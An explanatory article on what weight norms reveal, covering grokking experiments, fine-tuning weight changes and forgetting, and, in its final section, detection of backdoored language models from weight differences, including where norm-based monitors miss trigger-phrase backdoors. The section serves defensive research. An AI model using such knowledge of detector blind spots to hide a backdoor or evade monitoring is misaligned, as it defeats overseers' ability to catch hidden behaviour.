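If a particular norm allows generalisation, networks with different delays should reach about the same norm when they grok. Manir and Rupa (2026) tested this in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, using addition modulo 97 with 20% of the pairs. The table gives root-mean-square norms, which are the weight norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

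| Network | Weight decay | Delay after memorising (steps) | Norm at the start | Norm at grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, GELU | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.209 | 0.0236 |
| Fully connected, GELU | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.209 | 0.0225 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.209 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer | 1 | 58,000 | 0.126 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer | 5 | 12,000 | 0.120 | 0.0160 |
| Fully connected, half the width | 0.002 | 32,000 | 0.372 | 0.0695 |

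(The transformers used a different optimiser, so their weight decay values are not comparable with the others.)

The first five networks grokked at an average norm of 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. The norms of the first three are even closer together, although their delays range from 26,000 to 180,000 steps. Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function affects how fast the norm reaches a threshold, but not the threshold itself. They report a 6.9-fold difference in speed between ReLU and GELU, but the GELU network in that comparison had twice the weight decay. With equal weight decay, the difference is 3.3-fold.

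Each row is a single run, and the norms cluster only partly. The transformer with stronger weight decay grokked at a norm 37% below the other transformer's, and the narrower network grokked at about three times the norm of the wide ones. The norm at which one kind of network groks therefore can't be used to predict the norm for another kind.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained fully connected networks with 384 combinations of task, width, data, learning rate and weight decay, and tracked the norm in 20 of the runs. In 14 of those 20, the network generalised substantially later than it memorised the training data. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. The median ratio of the later norm to the earlier one was 0.42, and half of the ratios were between 0.31 and 0.54.

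The norm at memorisation did not predict how long grokking would take (a rank correlation of 0.06), but networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. But every run used weight decay, which shrinks the weights whether or not the network is learning a rule. The 14 falling curves are therefore consistent with the norm mattering, but they would probably look much the same if it did not.

Weight decay also had a weaker effect than the simple shrinking account predicts. In Kataria's fit to all the runs that grokked, doubling the weight decay shortened the time to generalisation by a factor of about 1.6, rather than the predicted 2. Doubling the share of pairs used for training shortened it by a factor of about 4.

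### Generalisation while the norm rises

The finding that networks need regularisation to generalise on modular addition depends partly on rounding errors. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained networks on modular arithmetic without weight decay. Once these networks had fitted all the training pairs, their updates mostly scaled up all the output scores by the same factor. As in logistic regression, this lowers the loss without changing any prediction.

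Eventually the scores become too large for the computer to calculate the loss accurately. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the correct answer's score is 30 above each of the other 112, the others together add only about 10⁻¹¹ to a sum of 1. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it rounds the sum to exactly 1. The computed loss and the gradient for the correct answer are then both zero. Prieto and colleagues call this "softmax collapse".

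In their experiments, generalisation stopped when softmax collapse began, and it stopped later with 64-bit arithmetic. Deliberately setting the correct answer's gradient to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way. When they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores, networks grokked three standard tasks without any regularisation, and the networks' weight norms rose substantially.

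On these tasks, generalising means replacing stored answers with a rule, or at least no longer depending on them. In the runs without weight decay, the norm therefore rose while the network's predictions came to follow a simpler rule, although people usually infer the opposite from a rising norm.

Prieto and colleagues also changed the optimiser so that it discarded the part of each update that only scales the scores. Networks then generalised quickly, without the usual long period of overfitting. Much of the delay in grokking thus seems to come from training steps that do little except enlarge the outputs. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, have since corrected the rounding error in the softmax calculation itself. The correction speeds up grokking when weight decay is used and prevents a collapse in accuracy when it is not.

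Regularisation does not have to lower the ordinary (ℓ2) weight norm either. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 97 with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm or on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Both penalties led to grokking, and with the ℓ1 penalty the ℓ2 norm increased while the network generalised. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms can easily move in opposite directions. For example, replacing a hundred weights of 0.1 with a single weight of 5 lowers the ℓ1 norm from 10 to 5 and raises the ℓ2 norm from 1 to 5.

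Notsawo and colleagues prove that a broad class of penalties produces the same two-stage pattern. While the training loss is large, its gradient dominates the penalty's. Once the loss is close to zero, the penalty drives the updates, but each step moves the weights only by an amount proportional to the learning rate α times the penalty strength β, so reaching the solution that the penalty favours takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(αβ). If that solution generalises, the network groks. The theorem assumes a weak penalty and a well-behaved loss near the starting point.

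Weight decay can favour the wrong solution. In one study, a model had to recover a list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from a limited set of measurements. With weight decay alone, the test error changed abruptly late in training, as in grokking, but the model had not found the right numbers. An ℓ1 penalty, which favours zeros, did lead to generalisation.

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports a limited counterexample, in which a network generalised without weight decay while its norm rose continuously. The network learned addition modulo 107 partly by imitating the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. With neither this teacher nor weight decay, it did not grok within 15,000 steps. The experiment therefore shows that a network can generalise with a rising norm when it has a teacher, but not that it can do so without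 one.

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, repeated the MNIST experiment of Liu and colleagues with an extra term in the loss that rewarded large weights. The network still grokked, and its weight norm rose throughout. In the same paper, a network that classified IMDb film reviews grokked while its norm fell, in line with the original account. The MNIST run is enough to refute the claim that the norm has to fall.

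### The same norm curve with different results

A falling norm is not enough to identify generalisation either. Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, trained networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST, using large initial weights and weak weight decay. For each depth, they compared two networks trained on different numbers of images. These networks differed clearly in when and how they generalised, but their norm curves largely overlapped and fell smoothly throughout. With 7,000 images, the test accuracy of the deeper networks rose in two separate bursts, neither of which was visible in the norm.

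The rank of the networks' internal features was more informative than the weight norm. Fan and colleagues computed it by counting the singular values of a layer's outputs that were above a small threshold. The rank dropped when the test accuracy began to rise, and in the runs with two bursts it dropped twice. This is a correlation in one family of networks, but feature rank is closer to effective complexity than the norm is.

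A network can also stop generalising without any sign of this in the norm. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network on part of MNIST without weight decay for ten million steps, far longer than usual. Its test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and later fell to about 50%, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. The norm had risen as the network generalised, but it did not distinguish the later collapse from the earlier period of good generalisation.

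### Holding the norm at a chosen value

The studies above mostly observed the norm or changed it along with something else. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the norm at a series of fixed values to see how the grokking delay changed. For their main task, addition modulo 59, they trained a small fully connected network without normalisation layers on 40% of the pairs.

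The network first trained freely with a weight decay of 1. Its norm rose to a peak as it memorised the pairs, then declined, and the network grokked at a norm of about 54.6. The norm at grokking varied only between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of data used for training rose from 30% to 65%. At a weight decay of 3, varying the learning rate tenfold changed the grokking time sevenfold but the norm at grokking by less than 1%. On their own, these results seem to strongly support a threshold.

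They then repeated the training with the same initial weights and data. After memorisation but before grokking, they began to multiply all the weights by a common factor after every step, to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. Training could still change the relative sizes of the weights, including each layer's share of the norm. The table gives the median number of steps before test accuracy reached 90%, for 16 runs per cell.

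| Held norm | Multiple of the usual value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network grokked at every norm in the table, so it did not need to reach 54.6. The norm did have a large effect on the timing. At the lower learning rate, raising it by about half, from 46.4 to 71.0, made grokking take 19 times as long. In a finer set of runs, the time T followed

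T ∝ e^(7.64ρ)

for values of ρ from 0.85 to 1.25, where ρ is the held norm divided by its usual value. Every additional 10% of the usual norm roughly doubles the time. At ρ = 1.30, the time was about 30% shorter than the formula predicts, so the growth slows down at the top of the range.

Truong and colleagues stopped an earlier version of the experiment after 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevents generalisation, because none of the networks at ρ = 1.30 had grokked by then. With 30,000 steps most of these networks grokked, and with 160,000 steps all of them did. Short runs may also explain other reports that a network "never" generalises.

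Rescaling the weights thousands of times does not seem to slow grokking by itself, because the networks held at ρ = 1.00 were rescaled in the same way and grokked at about the same time as a freely trained one. Some researchers have argued that the norm matters only because it changes the effective learning rate. If so, an eightfold change in the learning rate should affect grokking time more than a change of about half in the norm, but the eightfold change altered it by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

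The low-norm results have a different problem, because stronger weight decay also lowers the norm and speeds up grokking, and the networks held at low norms did no better than freely trained ones with the corresponding weight decay. Truong and colleagues therefore base their causal claim on the delays at high norms, which they say no weight decay setting can reproduce. That claim is slightly too strong. Their comparison runs all used a weight decay of 1 or more, but elsewhere in the paper they report grokking at a norm of about 63 with a weight decay of 0.3, so weaker weight decay can apparently reach at least the third row of the table.

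The effect also requires holding the norm for a long time. When the weights were rescaled only once and training then continued freely, the norm drifted back and the grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal. This fits Kataria's finding that the norm at memorisation does not predict the delay. The large initial weights in the MNIST experiments probably mattered because weight decay there was often much weaker. With a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the norm takes about 70,000 steps to halve, so a large starting norm lasts for most of the run.

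Truong and colleagues do not derive the exponential law from theory. One possible cause is that larger weights produce larger outputs, which lower the training loss and so leave smaller gradients to move the network towards the rule. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because AdamW, the optimiser they used, partly compensates for small gradients.

### How both sets of findings can be right

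These runs suggest that the usual norm at grokking results from two simultaneous processes. Weight decay lowers the norm while the network gradually learns the rule, which it does faster at lower norms. Similar networks with the same weight decay therefore tend to finish at similar norms, which explains the clusters. If the norm stays high or rises, the network can still learn the rule, but it may take much longer unless something else, such as a teacher or a different penalty, speeds it up. In these small tasks, the norm affects how soon a network generalises but does not by itself determine whether it does.

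For addition modulo 31, the smallest task, networks held at 0.85 times their usual norm memorised the training pairs but did not grok within the run, perhaps because representing the rule requires at least a certain norm. Truong and colleagues tested nothing above 1.30 times the usual norm, so they cannot rule out that grokking never happens at some higher norm.

Whether a network generalises also depends on the data. When Singh and colleagues trained a network without a teacher on only 20% of the pairs, it did not grok within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay.

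The architecture also matters. Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a one-layer attention model. With layer normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights before it, the total norm at grokking varied by about 15% with the amount of data. The norm of the final matrix, which turns the normalised features into output scores, varied by only 3% to 5%. Holding any one group of weights at a high norm at most doubled the time to grokking.

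When they removed layer normalisation, the total norm had an even stronger effect than in the fully connected network. The median grokking time went from 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 6,608 at the usual norm and 73,966 at 1.15 times. Every additional 10% of the usual norm made grokking take nearly five times as long. The law had the same form in both networks, but its rate has to be measured for each architecture.

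A second task, sparse parity, gave weaker support. The label depends on whether the number of ones among a few relevant bits is odd or even, and the network has to learn which bits those are. The norm at grokking again depended on weight decay and hardly at all on the learning rate, but it changed with the amount of data. Holding the norm high had the same effect as using weaker weight decay, so the experiment could not separate the two. Truong and colleagues suggest that parity has general solutions at many norms, while modular addition has essentially one, but they did not test this.

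### Reading a norm curve

Training settings affect what one can infer from a norm curve. With weight decay and a training loss near zero, the norm will usually fall until reducing it further would worsen the fit to the training data. The overlapping MNIST curves show that this fall alone is not evidence that the network has found a rule. Without weight decay, cross-entropy training tends to raise the norm whether or not the network goes on to generalise.

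The norm is most useful for judging how long to wait for a network to generalise, provided that the network has no normalisation layers and earlier runs used the same task, architecture and weight decay. Suppose those runs grokked at a norm of 54.6 after about 4,000 steps, and in a new run the norm has stayed near 63. If the new network has not generalised by step 10,000, the clamping results give no reason to abandon the run, since networks held at that norm typically needed about 13,000 steps. In a network with layer normalisation, the norm of the final matrix is a better measure than the total norm, though it has much less influence on the timing.

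The weight norm can help estimate how much longer a network will take to generalise, but only on tasks where someone has already measured the delay in earlier runs, using accuracy on held-out examples. For a new run, held-out accuracy shows directly whether the network has generalised yet.

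## Size of the weight change as a sign of what fine-tuning taught

The networks in the grokking experiments started from random weights. Developers of language models more often start from a model that already works, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If W_base is one of the base model's weight matrices and W_new is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight difference is

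ΔW = W_new − W_base.

This difference is the entire change that fine-tuning made to the matrix, and its norm is the distance the weights moved. A larger distance does not necessarily mean a larger change in behaviour.

*RAFT* (2026) evaluates a fine-tuning method meant to preserve a model's existing abilities, and takes a smaller weight change as evidence that the model forgot less. Standard fine-tuning moved the weights of SmolLM3-3B, a small language model, by an average relative distance of 0.0524, while the new method moved them by 0.0458, or 12.6% less. A method that simply taught the model less would also leave the weights closer to where they started. The model also scored better on two benchmarks of general ability, which is much more direct evidence that it forgot less.

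### A long step that changes nothing

In one example, a linear model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The base model has weights (1, 1), and x₂ is zero in all the data.

| Weights | Distance from base | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (2, 0) | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the base model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 101) | 100 | 1 | 2 | 102 |
| (1.1, 1) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

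The second model is 1,000 times as far from the base model as the third, yet it gives the same outputs as the base model on all the data. The third model's outputs are all 10% larger. The second model's large weight change affects its output only in the last column, which shows an input unlike any in the data.

The output on an input x changes by Δw·x, whose size is at most ‖Δw‖·‖x‖. If the inputs are of limited length, a short step therefore guarantees a small change in output. A long step does not guarantee a large change, just as a large norm does not imply complexity. A long step can have a small effect even when the inputs vary slightly in its direction. If x₁ is always 1 or −1 and x₂ is always 0.001 or −0.001, a step of length 100 in w₂ changes every output by 0.1, the same amount as a step of length 0.1 in w₁.

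Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions spanned by the inputs, so on this data it would leave w₂ unchanged. Other training methods might change it. Weight decay shrinks w₂ whether or not it affects the output on this data, and a method that tries random changes to the weights moves them in every direction.

The same reasoning applies to each matrix in a language model, where fine-tuning directly changes the matrix's output for an activation vector a by ΔW·a. Rescaling can also make ΔW large without changing the function, for example by scaling up the query weights and scaling down the key weights to match.

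### What predicts forgetting

Fine-tuning often damages abilities a model already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In one experiment from *MixSD* (2026), standard fine-tuning taught the language model Qwen3-1.7B a set of invented facts. The model recalled 99% of them, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 80.4% to 9.8%.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning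 caused much less forgetting.

Finding out why required far more runs than were practical with language models, so they built a small version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. For a digit, any label of the same parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

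One version of supervised fine-tuning labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used two labels for each parity. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity. Each method had about 500 runs across 15 learning rates and several training schedules, counting networks saved partway through training.

The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the base model gives answer y the probability π₀(y) and the fine-tuned model gives it π(y), the divergence is

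KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y)·log(π₀(y)/π(y)),

where the sum covers all possible answers. It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and large if the fine-tuned model has nearly ruled out answers that the base model considered likely. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over inputs from the new task.

Suppose that for an image of a 4, the base model gives each of the five even labels a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. One fine-tuned model gives each even label 19.8% and each odd label 0.2%. Another gives the label 0 a probability of 95%, each other even label 1% and each odd label 0.2%. Any even label counts as correct, so both fine-tuned models put 99% of the probability on correct answers, but the KL divergence between the base model and the fine-tuned model is 0.43 for the first and 2.09 for the second.

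The table shows how well a quadratic curve in each measure fitted the amount of forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, KL(π₀‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the models swapped, KL(π‖π₀) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
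| Weight change, Fisher-weighted ℓ2 norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, ℓ2 norm | 0.55 |
| Weight change, ℓ1 norm | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted norm counts a weight's change more heavily if the model's outputs are sensitive to that weight. In the two-weight model, a change in w₂ would add almost nothing to the norm. For small changes, the norm approximates the KL divergence, but fine-tuning can move the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

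The norms of the weight change carry some information about forgetting when the runs differ in learning rate and training length, because longer training or a higher learning rate usually moves the weights further and also causes more forgetting. But Shenfeld and colleagues found some networks that had not forgotten although their weights had moved a long way, and others that had forgotten although their weights had barely moved. The KL divergence avoids part of this problem because, like the function norm of Cheng and colleagues, it depends only on outputs.

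They also tested the KL explanation directly. For each image, they computed the correct-parity labels that would keep the network's outputs as close as possible to the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers to imitate mattered more than the training method.

Reinforcement learning tends to find such answers by itself. If the reward only distinguishes right from wrong, training reinforces the right answers the model already gives. If those answers keep their existing proportions, the result is the always-correct distribution closest to the starting one, measured by KL with the models swapped. For the image of a 4, that distribution gives each even label 20%. Supervised fine-tuning can instead pull the model towards an arbitrary choice, such as always answering 0.

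### Weight changes in language models

*MixSD* compares two measures of the weight change in fine-tuned language models, the raw distance and a Fisher-weighted distance. The Fisher-weighted distance correlated far more strongly with forgetting, which suggests that the direction of the change matters more than its size. In the digit experiment, however, Fisher weighting did no better than the plain spectral norm.

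*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a larger weight change did come with more forgetting. The paper compares GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with an evolution strategy, which tries many random changes to all the weights and moves towards those that score well, without computing gradients. On an arithmetic puzzle, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 56.4% accuracy with GRPO and 53.0% with the evolution strategy. After 500 training steps, the evolution strategy had changed the weights about 1,000 times as much as GRPO had.

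The evolution strategy also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, by about 10% from its best value, while GRPO left it stable. Most of the gain on the puzzle came in the first 200 steps, but the weights kept moving and the forgetting continued. Random changes move the weights in directions that are irrelevant to the puzzle, and some of those directions may matter for other tasks.

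The two methods also changed the weights in different patterns, so this comparison does not show that size itself caused the forgetting. GRPO changed about 95% of the weights by less than a millionth, while the evolution strategy left far fewer weights nearly unchanged. The effect on behaviour was also far from proportional to the size of the change. A thousandfold larger change brought no extra accuracy on the puzzle and a moderate loss on the other test.

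Even the number of changed weights can be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same kind of sparse change in reinforcement learning and traced it to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. In that format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, and updates much smaller than that are rounded away. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed the same but the changes were no longer sparse.

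### How far the KL result extends

There is a theoretical reason to expect a link between KL divergence and forgetting. *TMS* (2026) proves that if each answer receives a score between 0 and 1, the average score on a set of prompts changes by at most the average of

√(2·KL(π‖π₀)).

If the divergence is 0.02 on every prompt, the score can change by at most 20 percentage points. At 0.5 or above, the bound is uninformative, because no score can change by more than 100 percentage points. So a small divergence rules out extensive forgetting, but a large one does not imply it.

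The theorem also requires measuring the divergence on prompts from the old task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, which is far more practical because nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning. The theorem's guarantee does not cover that measurement, and they acknowledge that they cannot explain why a shift on the new task should disrupt old abilities.

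It also works less well for language models. In their own language-model experiments, the R² fell from 0.96 to 0.71. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.52 across several models, tasks and training methods, which is equivalent to an R² of 0.27 for a straight-line fit.

In their results, reinforcement learning always had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. Between two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, however, smaller divergence did not always come with less forgetting. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on general-knowledge questions, using answers from a larger model gave a divergence of 48.4 and an average loss of 28.9 percentage points on other tasks. Using the model's own answers gave a smaller divergence, 39.3, but a larger loss, 34.6 points. The scale of the divergence also varied by task. Training on arithmetic puzzles gave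 divergences of about 800 and 1,250 for losses of around 25 points. This difference in scale by itself weakens a correlation that pools all the tasks.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned two language models on synthetic news articles or biomedical documents and tested them on mathematics and instruction following. All four correlations between KL divergence and forgetting were positive for the news articles, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four were negative for the biomedical documents, the lowest being −0.55.

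Each of these correlations was computed from only six fine-tuned models. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none did. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting, so there was less variation to predict. These results are too weak to refute the KL explanation, but they give no reason to rely on it for every kind of fine-tuning.

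The size of the weight change is a single number, so it also cannot show which abilities a model has lost. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the weight change from standard fine-tuning on the news articles lowered the score in mathematics from 49.9% to 24.5% and in instruction following from 80.7% to 65.8%. The same change slightly raised the score on a test of reasoning about short stories, from 39.8% to 40.7%.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had gained most from post-training, the stage before release in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions and solve problems. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Fine-tuning seems to have moved the models partly back towards their state before post-training. Neither a norm nor a KL divergence measures the direction of such a change.

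### Detecting hidden behaviours from the weight difference

KL divergence also depends on the prompts used to measure it. If fine-tuning added a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, the divergence on ordinary prompts may be close to zero. Some researchers therefore look for backdoors in the weight difference, which they can examine without guessing the phrase.

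Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight change ΔW acts on it. The token rankings for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same directions whatever they are trained on, so a high raw score mostly reflects the base model rather than the token's presence in the trigger phrase.

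The solution is to compare each token's score with its scores in several harmless fine-tunes, and five are enough. Suppose one token scores 9, and its scores in harmless fine-tunes average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is only 0.4 standard deviations above normal. Another token scores 3, but its scores in harmless fine-tunes average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second token is the suspicious one because it is 10 standard deviations above normal.

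With this comparison, the top-ranked token belonged to the hidden phrase in all 14 ordinary test cases on two small language models, whereas the method found nothing without it. The evidence comes from an artificial task and from models of up to about a billion parameters, so it may not apply to larger ones. A high score also does not show which weights produce the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their base values, the behaviour still appeared in 97% of tests.

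Khilar's detector wrongly flagged two of six harmless models because of the overall size of their weight differences, ΔW. A harmless fine-tune with different training settings can have a larger ΔW throughout, which raises the scores of many tokens at once. Rescaling each ΔW to the typical norm of harmless fine-tunes, which discards its overall size, removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor.

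In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use weight differences to monitor a model while it runs. They split the differences for two matrices in each layer into singular vectors and keep the 20 strongest from each. They record how closely the model's activations align with each vector during ordinary conversations, then flag any input that falls outside that range. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, the method caught at least 93% of cases in eight and 67% in the ninth, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts.

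Subtracting the base model's weights was important. When the directions came from the fine-tuned weights themselves, the share caught ranged from 7% to 100% across five of the models, even with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

They also tried a simpler method based on size. For each prompt, they subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and computed the norm of the difference. They flagged a prompt if this norm was higher than for 98% of ordinary prompts. This method measures the change on actual inputs, so weight changes in directions absent from those inputs don't affect it. It still gave very uneven results on the same five models.

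| Model | Phrase present, flagged by directions | Phrase present, flagged by norm | Harmful request without the phrase, flagged by norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In three of the five models, the norm flagged harmful requests more often when the trigger phrase was absent. Zhong and Raghunathan explain that fine-tuning had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to comply with them when the phrase appeared. Both changed the activations. The backdoor caused the larger change in the first model, and the safety training did in the third. Different directions can distinguish these two causes, but a norm can't.

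Directions can also show ordinary behaviour that a model learned in fine-tuning, such as using emoji. Zhong and Raghunathan collected the conversations that aligned most strongly with each direction in three widely used models, and had another language model summarise them. Emoji came up in the summaries for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. On 50 prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

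The number of directions was only a rough guide to behaviour, since OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama despite having fewer emoji directions. Mathematics made up 5% to 8% of the samples the researchers took from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but only 1.5% of OLMo's directions concerned mathematics. They suggest that the mathematics data may not have changed OLMo's behaviour much, because the model solved only 8.5% of the problems on a school mathematics test. They recommend relying mainly on tests of the model's behaviour to check conclusions drawn from the directions.
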